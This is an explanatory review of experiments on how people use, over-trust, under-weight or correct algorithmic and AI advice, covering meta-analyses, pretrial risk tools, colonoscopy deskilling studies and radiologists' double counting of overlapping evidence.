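Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task with definite right answers. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers had made up the others. The algorithm classified 87 per cent correctly, while people working alone managed 51.1 per cent, about as good as guessing. Each version of the experiment had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each.

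Seeing the algorithm's answers raised people's accuracy to 61.9 per cent. Telling them that the algorithm was about 87 per cent accurate raised their accuracy to 74.6 per cent. Shading the words that most influenced the algorithm's answers, without mentioning its accuracy, raised theirs almost as much, to 72.5 per cent.

Lai and Tan also found some evidence that people can tell good advice from bad. In all five versions where they checked this, participants followed correct advice more often than incorrect advice. But the difference was statistically significant in only two, and in one of those the shading fell on randomly chosen words, which could not have helped anyone spot an error.

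The difference was also small, at least in the version with the real shading, where participants followed 78.7 per cent of the algorithm's answers. Given their accuracy and the algorithm's, this implies that they followed about 79 per cent of the correct answers and 74 per cent of the incorrect ones. In every 1,000 reviews, they would have corrected about 34 errors and changed about 179 correct answers to incorrect ones. Their *d′* works out at about 0.2, compared with 1.5 for the imaginary radiologist. Each version included only about 200 judgements of incorrect answers, so a difference of this size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

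Other details changed people's reliance more than the correctness of the advice did. Participants followed the algorithm more often when they saw random shading than when they saw none. They also followed it more often when told it was about 50 per cent accurate, which is no better than chance on a question with two possible answers. When Lai and Tan added that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", the effect disappeared. The algorithm's answers were the same throughout, so these details changed people's willingness to follow it without helping them judge it.

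### A meter that moved at random

The participants who judged hotel reviews could barely do the task themselves, which may be why they could not judge the advice. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) instead asked people about something they know better than any algorithm does, their own feelings. In this pilot, first presented in 2017, twelve people wrote about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. As they typed, an "E-meter" appeared to measure how positive or negative their writing was, but it actually moved at random with each word of more than four letters.

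Participants gave the meter a median accuracy rating of 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Several had tested it as they wrote. One saw it rise after typing "father" and "trust" and concluded that it recognised these as good words. When its reading differed from their own judgement, some made excuses for it. One wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with". Springer and colleagues suggest that people looked for confirmation of what the researchers had told them about the system.

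Twelve people are far too few to estimate how common this is, as Springer and colleagues acknowledge. The first four were the researchers' own contacts, and the researchers used each one's comments to fix flaws in the system before the next person tried it. The pilot didn't include a working meter, so it can't measure how well people tell a good meter from a bad one. It does suggest that people with the relevant knowledge can still misjudge an algorithm if they test it by looking for cases where it seems right.

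### Corrections that made forecasts worse

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an experiment that compared recommendations after human review with the same recommendations without review. The 292 participants in Switzerland, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test, using profiles with nine facts about each student. They could choose to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The two sets of estimates were almost identical because the researchers had picked human estimates within two percentiles of the model's.

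For 108 participants, the estimate they received became their final answer. The other 184 could adjust it, and did so 63 per cent of the time. Their adjustments made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 18.0 percentiles with adjustment and 17.4 without, a statistically significant difference.

Participants also failed to focus their adjustments on the worst estimates. Sele and Chugunova found that participants adjusted 60 per cent of the least accurate quarter of estimates, which were at least 26 percentiles off, and 64 per cent of the rest. The adjustments averaged 9.6 percentiles for the worst estimates and 11.3 for the others. The researchers conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake".

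But these participants, like those in the pretrial task, had only the facts the model used, so they could not distinguish a student who had done surprisingly well from one who had not. Everyone also judged the same 20 students, so the worst quarter contained only about five, and something unusual about a few profiles could explain why people corrected them less. The overall loss of accuracy does not depend on those five students, and it shows that letting reviewers adjust predictions can do harm when they have no extra information.

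Participants were nevertheless happier when they could adjust the model's estimates. They reported more confidence in their predictions, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41, even though those predictions were worse. People chose the model over the human source 66 per cent of the time when they could not change its estimates, and seven percentage points more often when they could. An institution that judged review by how much its staff liked it would mistakenly conclude that it was working.

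### Results from many experiments

These experiments cover only a few tasks. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, an algorithm alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after receiving the algorithm's input.

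To compare such different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People with an algorithm did better than people alone by 0.64 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the algorithm, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). Green and Chen found the same pattern in 2019, in experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues did not include.

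The averages combine two opposite results. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the algorithm alone when the algorithm was better than people, but the combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better. Part of this difference arises because a weaker algorithm leaves more errors for people to correct. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest that people who are good at a task are better at deciding when to trust the algorithm.

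In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, an algorithm was right 73 per cent of the time on two different tasks. People alone identified 55 per cent of fake hotel reviews correctly, and with the algorithm they reached 69 per cent, which was worse than the algorithm alone. For photographs of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, and with the algorithm they reached 90 per cent, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the algorithm's 27 errors in every 100 pictures. The algorithm made equally many errors in both tasks, so people must have been much better at judging its advice about birds, where they could look at the picture and form a sound opinion of their own.

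Results also depended on the kind of task. When people chose between fixed options, as they do in most of the reviews that laws require, people and algorithms together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When people created something, such as text or an image, the average effect was positive (0.19), but it came from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. Explanations, displays of the algorithm's confidence and the type of participant made no significant difference.

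The results of individual experiments varied so much that the average can't predict what will happen in any one hospital or court. A good result in one task also may not carry over to another that looks similar. For example, people can often recognise faces, but people helped by an algorithm were no more accurate than the algorithm alone in any of the earlier studies reviewed in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which reports experiments on deciding whether two photographs show the same person.

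The 2024 analysis mostly covered conventional algorithms, which classify or predict. In October 2026, the same team published an update in *AutoAnalysis* on generative AI, which produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). The update drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Even with this more capable technology, people with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (by 0.35).

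That second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the update, because most experiments never measured how well the AI performed alone. The few that did may be unusual. AI agents also did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting their results, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

In the update, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better on both comparisons, whereas in 2024 the division of labour had made no significant difference. Explanations were now associated with larger gains over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as leads for further experiments, since studies that divide the work or explain the advice may differ from the others in many ways.

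Another possibility is that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines all 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and reports that most left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether they had been right. Combinations of people and algorithms did somewhat better in studies that gave this feedback. In studies that provided explanations, the combinations outperformed the better of the person or the algorithm alone when participants also received feedback, and did worse than it when they did not. However, these studies also differed in other ways, and feedback had the opposite effect in Green and Chen's experiment, where participants learned each outcome but received no explanation of the prediction.

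## Why experience teaches reviewers little about an algorithm's errors

A judge or doctor may use the same tool for years and see many more cases than the 40 someone might see in an experiment, but courts and hospitals rarely provide the feedback needed to learn the tool's weaknesses. Reviewers need outcomes that are visible, prompt, numerous and informative. Weather forecasters get such outcomes and learn from them. They give a probability of rain, find out the next day whether it rained, and repeat this hundreds of times a year.

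### What one outcome can reveal

Suppose a tool estimates a defendant's chance of missing court at 30 per cent. The judge releases him, and he doesn't appear. The estimate may still have been sound, since three in ten defendants with that risk will miss court.

The outcome is still weak evidence. If the judge had thought the true risk for such defendants was equally likely to be 30 or 50 per cent, the judge should now think there is a 62.5 per cent chance that the higher figure is correct. To tell the two apart with 95 per cent reliability, the judge would have to see what happened to about 60 similar defendants.

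Single outcomes can also mislead reviewers about who forecasts better. Suppose the true risk is 30 per cent, the tool reports 30 per cent and the judge believes it is 10 per cent. Of 100 such defendants, 70 will appear, and the judge's figure will be closer to the outcome each time. But the judge is so far off in the other 30 cases that the tool has the better average Brier score, 0.21 against 0.25. A judge who counted only whose forecast was closer would think they were beating the tool by 70 to 30.

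In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) found signs of this in data from Green and Chen's pretrial experiment. In the Update condition, people's first estimates were closer to the outcome than the algorithm's in 36 per cent of cases and equally close in about 30 per cent. The algorithm was therefore closer in only about 34 per cent, even though its average score was better.

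### How many cases a reviewer would need

Yes-or-no labels are easier to check, but chance can still mislead a reviewer who has checked only a few. Suppose a radiologist knows that some software is right either 70 or 80 per cent of the time and wants to find out which. After checking 20 labels, the radiologist's best guess will be wrong about 30 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 5 per cent takes about 200 labels. To compare two programs of unknown accuracy on separate sets of scans, the radiologist needs about 290 scans per program for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

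Knowing the software's overall accuracy is also less useful to a reviewer than knowing which recommendations to doubt. If the software is weaker on a kind of scan that makes up one in 20 scans, the radiologist has to read 4,000 scans to see 200 of that kind. Large faults are much easier to find. Software that is right 80 per cent of the time has only a one in 625 chance of being wrong four times in a row, so a radiologist who sees it fail on four scans of the same unusual kind has good reason to be suspicious.

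Reviewers may also learn the right answers too late to use them. A criminal case can take months, a loan can run for years, and a cancer that a doctor misses may not cause symptoms until long afterwards. By the time enough results have come in, the developer may have updated the software, leaving the reviewer with experience of a version that nobody uses any more.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

In many cases, reviewers never see the outcome they would need to check a score. If the judge detains the woman whose hospital stay gave her a score of 5, she cannot miss court, so nothing that happens later can show that the score was too high. Statisticians call this problem *selective labels*, because the decision determines which cases have a known outcome. Lenders face it too, since an applicant they turn down cannot default.

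Selective labels hide some mistakes more than others. A judge who releases someone dangerous may well read about it in the newspaper, but cannot see whether a person kept in jail would have come back to court. If judges obey every warning from a tool, they will never see evidence that any of its warnings was false.

A judge who sometimes releases people against the tool's advice learns a little more, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Suppose the tool estimates that each of 100 defendants has a 40 per cent risk of missing court. The judge releases the ten who seem most reliable, and two of them miss court. The tool may overstate the risk for all 100, in which case the judge should release many more. Or the tool may be right on average and the judge chose well. The result could also be luck. If the tool is right on average and the judge chose no better than chance, two or fewer of the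 ten would still miss court about 17 per cent of the time.

Developers have the same difficulty. Green and Chen built their pretrial algorithm using only data on released defendants, so they had no outcomes for the people whom judges considered too risky to release. Researchers can partly get around this by comparing strict and lenient judges who receive similar cases, but an individual judge sees only the results of their own decisions.

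In hospitals, it can be hard to notice when an algorithm fails to raise an alarm. The Epic Sepsis Model alerts staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that hundreds of American hospitals were using the model before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Staff could have noticed that most alerts were false, but the missed cases were harder to connect with the model because there was no alert to review.

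### How people react to mistakes they do see

When people do see an algorithm make a mistake, they often hold it against the algorithm more than they should. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to stake a bonus on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. One task was to predict business students' performance from their applications. People who had seen the model's forecasts and how far off they were chose it less often than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it outperform the person. When both made mistakes, participants also lost confidence in the model faster than in the person.

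Nobody could predict perfectly how the students would do, so some mistakes were inevitable. Participants needed to judge the model by whether its mistakes were smaller than the alternative's. Those who abandoned it chose less accurate forecasts.

More feedback can make this worse. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1986 experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which participants used three grades to guess whether a student had made the honours roll. A simple rule, to guess "honours" for anyone with at least two As, was right 70 per cent of the time. The experimenters warned one group that most people could not beat it. Most participants departed from the rule anyway and scored lower than it would have. Those who received feedback departed from it more, much as people in Green and Chen's Feedback condition drifted away from the algorithm. People probably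 look for an explanation each time the rule fails, even though the three grades may not contain one.

People do not start out distrusting algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave participants the same advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. In tasks such as guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph, participants relied more on the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. This preference weakened when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters who worked in national security relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

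These results are compatible with Dietvorst's, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail. Dietvorst and his colleagues also found in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Aversion to an algorithm therefore depends on whether people have seen it fail and whether they have some control over its output.

Liang and colleagues showed that people can learn to use an imperfect algorithm well. Their participants, who were psychology students in the first experiments, judged whether mammograms showed cancer or which way a cloud of dots was moving. They received advice from an algorithm that they knew was 70 per cent accurate. Without advice, participants were right about 95 per cent of the time on the easier images and about 52 per cent on the harder ones. They learned to ignore the advice on the easy images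 and rely on it for the hard ones, which was the best strategy available.

This is the clearest evidence that experience can help, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers told participants how accurate the algorithm was, trained them on the task and gave them summaries of their own performance. The algorithm was also just as accurate on hard images as on easy ones, so participants only had to learn when they needed help, not which kinds of image the algorithm got wrong.

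### Doctors who believed a false classification

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors could discover such a fault from the results of their own decisions. Doctors recruited online treated 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as barely sensitive. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was worthless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

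In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. The 105 doctors gave it to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients but 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other.

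In the second experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so the correct rating of its effectiveness was zero. The 118 doctors gave it to 78 per cent of the "highly sensitive" group and 37 per cent of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among lay people.

The doctors' belief in the classification is easier to defend than their belief in the useless drug. A typical doctor in the first experiment gave the drug to about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, the two recovery rates would differ by 14 percentage points or more about a third of the time by chance. So a doctor who began by trusting the AI had little evidence against a moderate difference between the groups. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been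 reasonable, since the doctors knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested.

The doctors' ratings in the second experiment are harder to justify. A typical doctor saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, and the two groups recovered at similar rates, which is strong evidence that the drug was not powerful. In both experiments, the ratings for the "highly sensitive" group were close to 70, the same as the recovery rate among treated patients. Many doctors may have judged the drug by the treated patients alone and ignored those who recovered without it.

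The doctors saw a different kind of evidence from Dietvorst's participants, which may explain why their persistence looks like the opposite of what Dietvorst found. Dietvorst's participants could see each time a forecast was wrong. In the drug experiments, no single patient's outcome could show that the AI was wrong, because a "highly sensitive" patient may still fail to recover. The fault could be found only by comparing recovery rates. People may therefore overreact to an obvious mistake but overlook a serious fault that shows up only across many cases.

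People may fail to correct even an obvious mistake if nobody points it out. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked participants to classify pictures of tissue by their mix of dark and light cells. A simulated AI advised them correctly on 50 of 60 pictures but was always wrong on the ten in which 40 per cent of the cells were dark. Although the right answer was visible in each picture, participants picked up the AI's error and kept making it when they later worked without the AI.

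### Misjudging one's own skill

To decide whether to override a recommendation, reviewers also need to know how good their own judgement is. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), Gaole He, Lucie Kuiper and Ujwal Gadiraju had 249 people answer logic questions with advice from an AI. Participants who overestimated their own performance, which the researchers call an illusion of competence, tended to rely too little on the advice, and this made their final answers worse.

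They also tried a tutorial that showed participants their own mistakes and that the AI could be wrong too. People then judged their own performance more realistically, and those who had overestimated themselves relied on the AI more appropriately. But the tutorial may have made reliance worse among people who had underestimated themselves, so a hospital that gave it to all staff could harm that group while helping the overconfident.

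Ordinary work may do little to reduce overconfidence. The judge who puts the risk at 10 per cent is closer to the outcome than the tool in 70 cases out of 100, so most cases seem to confirm that the judge has good judgement. Liang and colleagues also cite research in which more knowledgeable people are less willing to take advice from algorithms or other people.

Professional experience does have advantages. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which experienced primary care doctors resisted an AI's wrong diagnoses better than medical students did. Their knowledge of medicine helped them, and they could have gained it without ever using the AI.

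### Losing the skill to check

Using an algorithm might even erode this kind of knowledge. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen, but the doctor still has to find any it misses. The usual measure of doctors' skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

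Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The clinics were taking part in a randomised trial, so they used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The fall of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

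However, this study was observational, and the software was not the only thing that changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors might have found fewer adenomas because they were busier or more tired. He also questioned whether doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

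On days with the software, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent, lower than before the doctors had any software, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the software helps, this drop could mean that something had made adenomas rarer or harder to find in all examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors had become worse at finding adenomas without the software, and that earlier trials may have exaggerated its benefits by comparing it with doctors whose skills had declined.

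The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five female doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 men, though the men's drop could be due to chance. The clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which Budzyń and colleagues say might be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

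In one of several letters to the journal about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may redirect their attention when software takes over part of a task, for example by spending less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need when the software fails or misleads them. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that only rigorous trials could show whether the effect was real.

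Two other studies found no such decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years after it installed software in half its examination rooms. Detection rates without the software did not fall, and the doctors who had been best at finding adenomas continued to improve. But critics noted in a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), that doctors found more large adenomas, and invasive cancer at more than twice the rate, in patients examined without the software. They suggested that the software might draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Patients were not randomly assigned to the rooms, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

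Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly in Norway, in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

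| Doctors | Measure | Before software | With software | Without it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | Any adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | Growth of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | Growth of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times the odds at the start (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval is consistent with a modest loss of skill, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69.

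The Norwegian result is some evidence against a large, rapid loss of skill, although only 13 doctors took part and the study's measure excluded the smallest growths. Both studies also measured doctors' performance with the software off, whereas a reviewer works with it on and has to keep looking for growths it has not marked.

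## How experts combine advice with what they already know

In most of the experiments described so far, participants had the same facts as the algorithm and little to add. Working experts often know more. The judge who hears about the hospital stay has good reason to reject the score of 5, and a doctor can learn more by talking to the patient. Even an excellent algorithm can't use facts it never receives, so this contextual information is the strongest argument for having a reviewer.

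The reviewer still has to decide how far to depart from the recommendation in light of that knowledge, and even specialists find this difficult.

### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

A white patch on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, the patch is probably pus from pneumonia, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. Software that analyses only the image can't take the cough into account. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested whether radiologists do better with such facts about the patient, and whether they do better with an AI's predictions.

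The 227 radiologists mostly worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. They examined X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients, estimated the probability of each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. For some patients they saw only the X-ray. For others they also saw the AI's predictions, the clinical history, or both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Some radiologists read the same cases with and without the AI, so the researchers could compare the same person's two estimates for each case.

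The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It used only the image. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and looked at 50 examples of its predictions.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so five chest specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, read every case with its clinical history. A condition counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50 per cent. Accuracy in this study therefore means agreement with the panel rather than with a confirmed diagnosis. The main results cover two broad categories: lung opacities, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

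CheXpert was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. Statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' estimates raised the AUC to 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates added useful information.

The clinical history brought radiologists' estimates about 4 per cent closer to the panel's verdicts. The panel had read the same history, so part of this gain may come from both groups reacting to the notes in the same way. Access to the AI did not bring the estimates significantly closer to the verdicts on average. The radiologists did take the AI into account, because their estimates moved 18 per cent closer to its predictions.

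This average combines two opposite effects. Radiologists who saw the AI's prediction did better when it gave a condition a very low probability, but worse when it gave a middling one. The predictions also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, and worsened the performance of those who would otherwise have been confident that nothing was wrong. People who combined evidence correctly would never do worse on average for seeing a prediction, because they could disregard it when it was uninformative.

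### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to a mistake about overlapping evidence, which is easiest to explain using odds. A probability of 10 per cent equals odds of 1 to 9. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence is when the condition is present than when it is absent.

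Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a certain condition, and a radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by 4. The odds are now 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. The AI then flags the same patient, and its flag alone would also multiply the odds by 4. If the two readings are independent, meaning that they share nothing except the patient's true condition, the odds become 16 to 9, or 64 per cent. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, its flag adds nothing, and the probability is still about 31 per cent. A radiologist who treats the readings as independent in that case will give a probability about twice as high as it should be.

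Agarwal and colleagues call this mistake *signal dependence neglect*. They combine it with a second possible error, giving the AI too little weight, in a model based on work that the economist David Grether published in 1980:

final odds = (AI's multiplier)^*b* × (odds from the radiologist's own reading)^*d*

A radiologist who weighs everything correctly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and uses a multiplier that reflects only what the AI adds to their own reading. If *b* is 0.5, a multiplier of 4 has the effect of its square root, 2. If *b* is 0, the radiologist ignores the AI.

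Under-weighting the AI can waste good advice, but it can't make advice harmful if it is the only error. Imagine that the two readings really are independent, so the right answer is 64 per cent. A radiologist with a *b* of 0.5 moves from 31 to only 47 per cent. If they recommend follow-up whenever the probability is above 40 per cent, the AI has changed their decision, and changed it correctly. If they wait for 60 per cent, their decision stays the same, and they are no worse off than without the AI. An estimate that moves towards the right answer and stops short can only cross a threshold that the right answer has also crossed. (An individual patient may still be unlucky, since the right probability doesn't guarantee the right diagnosis.)

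Double counting removes this protection. If both readings are based on the same shadow, the radiologist should stay at 31 per cent. Moving to 64 per cent crosses both thresholds and leads to follow-up that the evidence does not justify.

The model fits the radiologists' behaviour best when it includes both errors, with a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 0.88. The radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and they treated its predictions as independent of what they had already seen. Under-weighting the AI made the second error smaller but did not remove it. In the example, a radiologist with a *b* of 0.26 would still move from 31 to 39 per cent when the AI had added nothing.

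Neglecting overlap can even push an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the probability of disease at 60 per cent, while the AI puts it at 30 per cent. Because 30 is well above the usual 10 per cent, the AI's figure looks like further evidence of disease. With a *b* of 0.26, the radiologist would raise the estimate to about 68 per cent. But if the AI had already extracted everything the image could reveal, the right estimate would be 30 per cent. The radiologists made a similar mistake when the AI's figure was between 20 and 60 per cent. They raised their estimates on average, although correct use of the AI's prediction would have lowered them.

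The model also identifies the readings in which this should happen. In these, 23 per cent of the total, the AI moved radiologists' estimates about four percentage points further from the panel's verdicts. In another 25 per cent, the model predicted that the AI would help, and estimates moved nearly ten points closer. In the remaining half, the model made no firm prediction, and estimates moved about three points further away. The gains and losses almost cancel out, which is why the AI seemed to make no difference.

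The researchers did not register this part of the analysis in advance, and they had to infer the overlap statistically because nobody can observe which features of an image a radiologist responded to. The weights varied a good deal between radiologists. About 48 per cent of radiologists did better with the AI. Experience did not reliably predict who would benefit, but Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

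### A test in which doctors knew about the overlap

In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) set the overlap themselves, so they didn't have to infer it. They asked 372 Danish primary care physicians about fictional patients who might have a urinary tract infection. In the first part, each physician estimated the probability of infection for six patients, before and after seeing each patient's test result.

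The researchers randomly assigned physicians to receive the result from either an imaginary AI tool or a dipstick, a strip that doctors routinely use to test urine. They gave both tests the same accuracy, with each detecting 80 per cent of infections and correctly clearing 60 per cent of patients without one. A positive result should therefore double the odds of infection, and a negative one should divide them by three. A physician who initially put the chance of infection at 50 per cent should raise it to 67 per cent after a positive result or lower it to 25 per cent after a negative one.

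The dipstick moved physicians' estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points, and the AI moved them by 41 per cent less. About a third of the physicians in the AI group barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7 per cent in the dipstick group. When asked what they had considered, those who ignored the AI mentioned distrust or a lack of transparency more often. None of the physicians mentioned legal liability, perhaps because individual doctors in Denmark rarely face malpractice claims.

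Physicians who did use the AI responded to its positive results as strongly as others did to a positive dipstick, but they responded too weakly to its negative results. They correctly treated a negative dipstick as more informative than a positive one, as doctors learn to do in training, but treated the AI's positive and negative results as equally informative, although they had seen the same accuracy figures. As a result, they were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic prescription after a negative result from the AI than after a negative dipstick.

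The second part of the experiment makes it unlikely that the physicians were cautious about the AI because it used information they already had, though some caution for that reason could have been reasonable. The tool supposedly drew on patients' records, and the physicians had already read about each patient's other illnesses and prescriptions. A result based partly on the same information should change their judgment less than a fresh urine test.

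In that part, physicians assessed three more patients and saw both the AI and dipstick results, which always agreed. The researchers told one group that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, and repeated this under the dipstick result on every screen. They told the other group that the AI had not used the dipstick. Physicians who combined the results correctly would have changed their estimates by about seven percentage points less in the first group, because the dipstick added little or no information. Both groups changed their estimates by almost the same amount. Physicians were also more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a positive AI result with a redundant positive dipstick than after an equally informative AI result alone.

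The patients were fictional and the tool had no track record, so physicians might handle a real tool differently after using it for months. But the experiment shows that telling experts about the overlap, even as they make the decision, may not be enough to make them adjust. It also strengthens the explanation of the radiologists' behaviour, since the same mistake appeared when the researchers controlled the evidence.

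### Too much confidence in one's own evidence

People can give advice too little weight because they underrate it or because they overrate their own knowledge. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tried to separate these causes in a fact-checking experiment. In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw an estimate of the probability that each statement was true from GPT-4o, a leading language model at the time. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70 per cent of the statements given a 70 per cent probability were true.

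Participants classified 73.5 per cent of statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3 per cent they would have achieved by always following the AI. But whether they did better than the AI depended on the AI's figure for the statement. When that figure was 50 per cent, participants were right 62 per cent of the time, while following the AI would have been no better than tossing a coin. When it was below 33 or above 69 per cent, participants were less accurate than if they had followed the AI.

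Participants were also overconfident. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16 per cent were false. The researchers estimate that participants gave the AI roughly the weight it deserved but gave far too much to their own evidence.

The radiologists appear to have made the opposite mistake, giving their own reading roughly the right weight and the AI far too little. This difference matters for training, because better information about the AI's accuracy might help the radiologists, whereas the fact-checkers needed a more realistic view of their own accuracy. In both studies, however, the distinction depends on a statistical model of beliefs that nobody can observe directly.

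The AI's figure also affected how hard people worked. Participants spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI rated it 50 per cent likely. Spending less time on easy cases can be sensible, but it is a problem for review when the AI gives a wrong answer with high confidence, because the reviewer is then least likely to look for contrary evidence. In this experiment, the reduced effort did little harm to the quality of people's own evidence. Failing to make the best use of the AI's figure and their own assessment together did more harm, accounting for at least 7.7 per cent of participants' wrong answers.

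### The same weight in every case

Many of these errors would result from a habit that Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) call *naïve advice weighting* in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. They propose that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weight every time, whether or not they know something valuable that the algorithm lacks.

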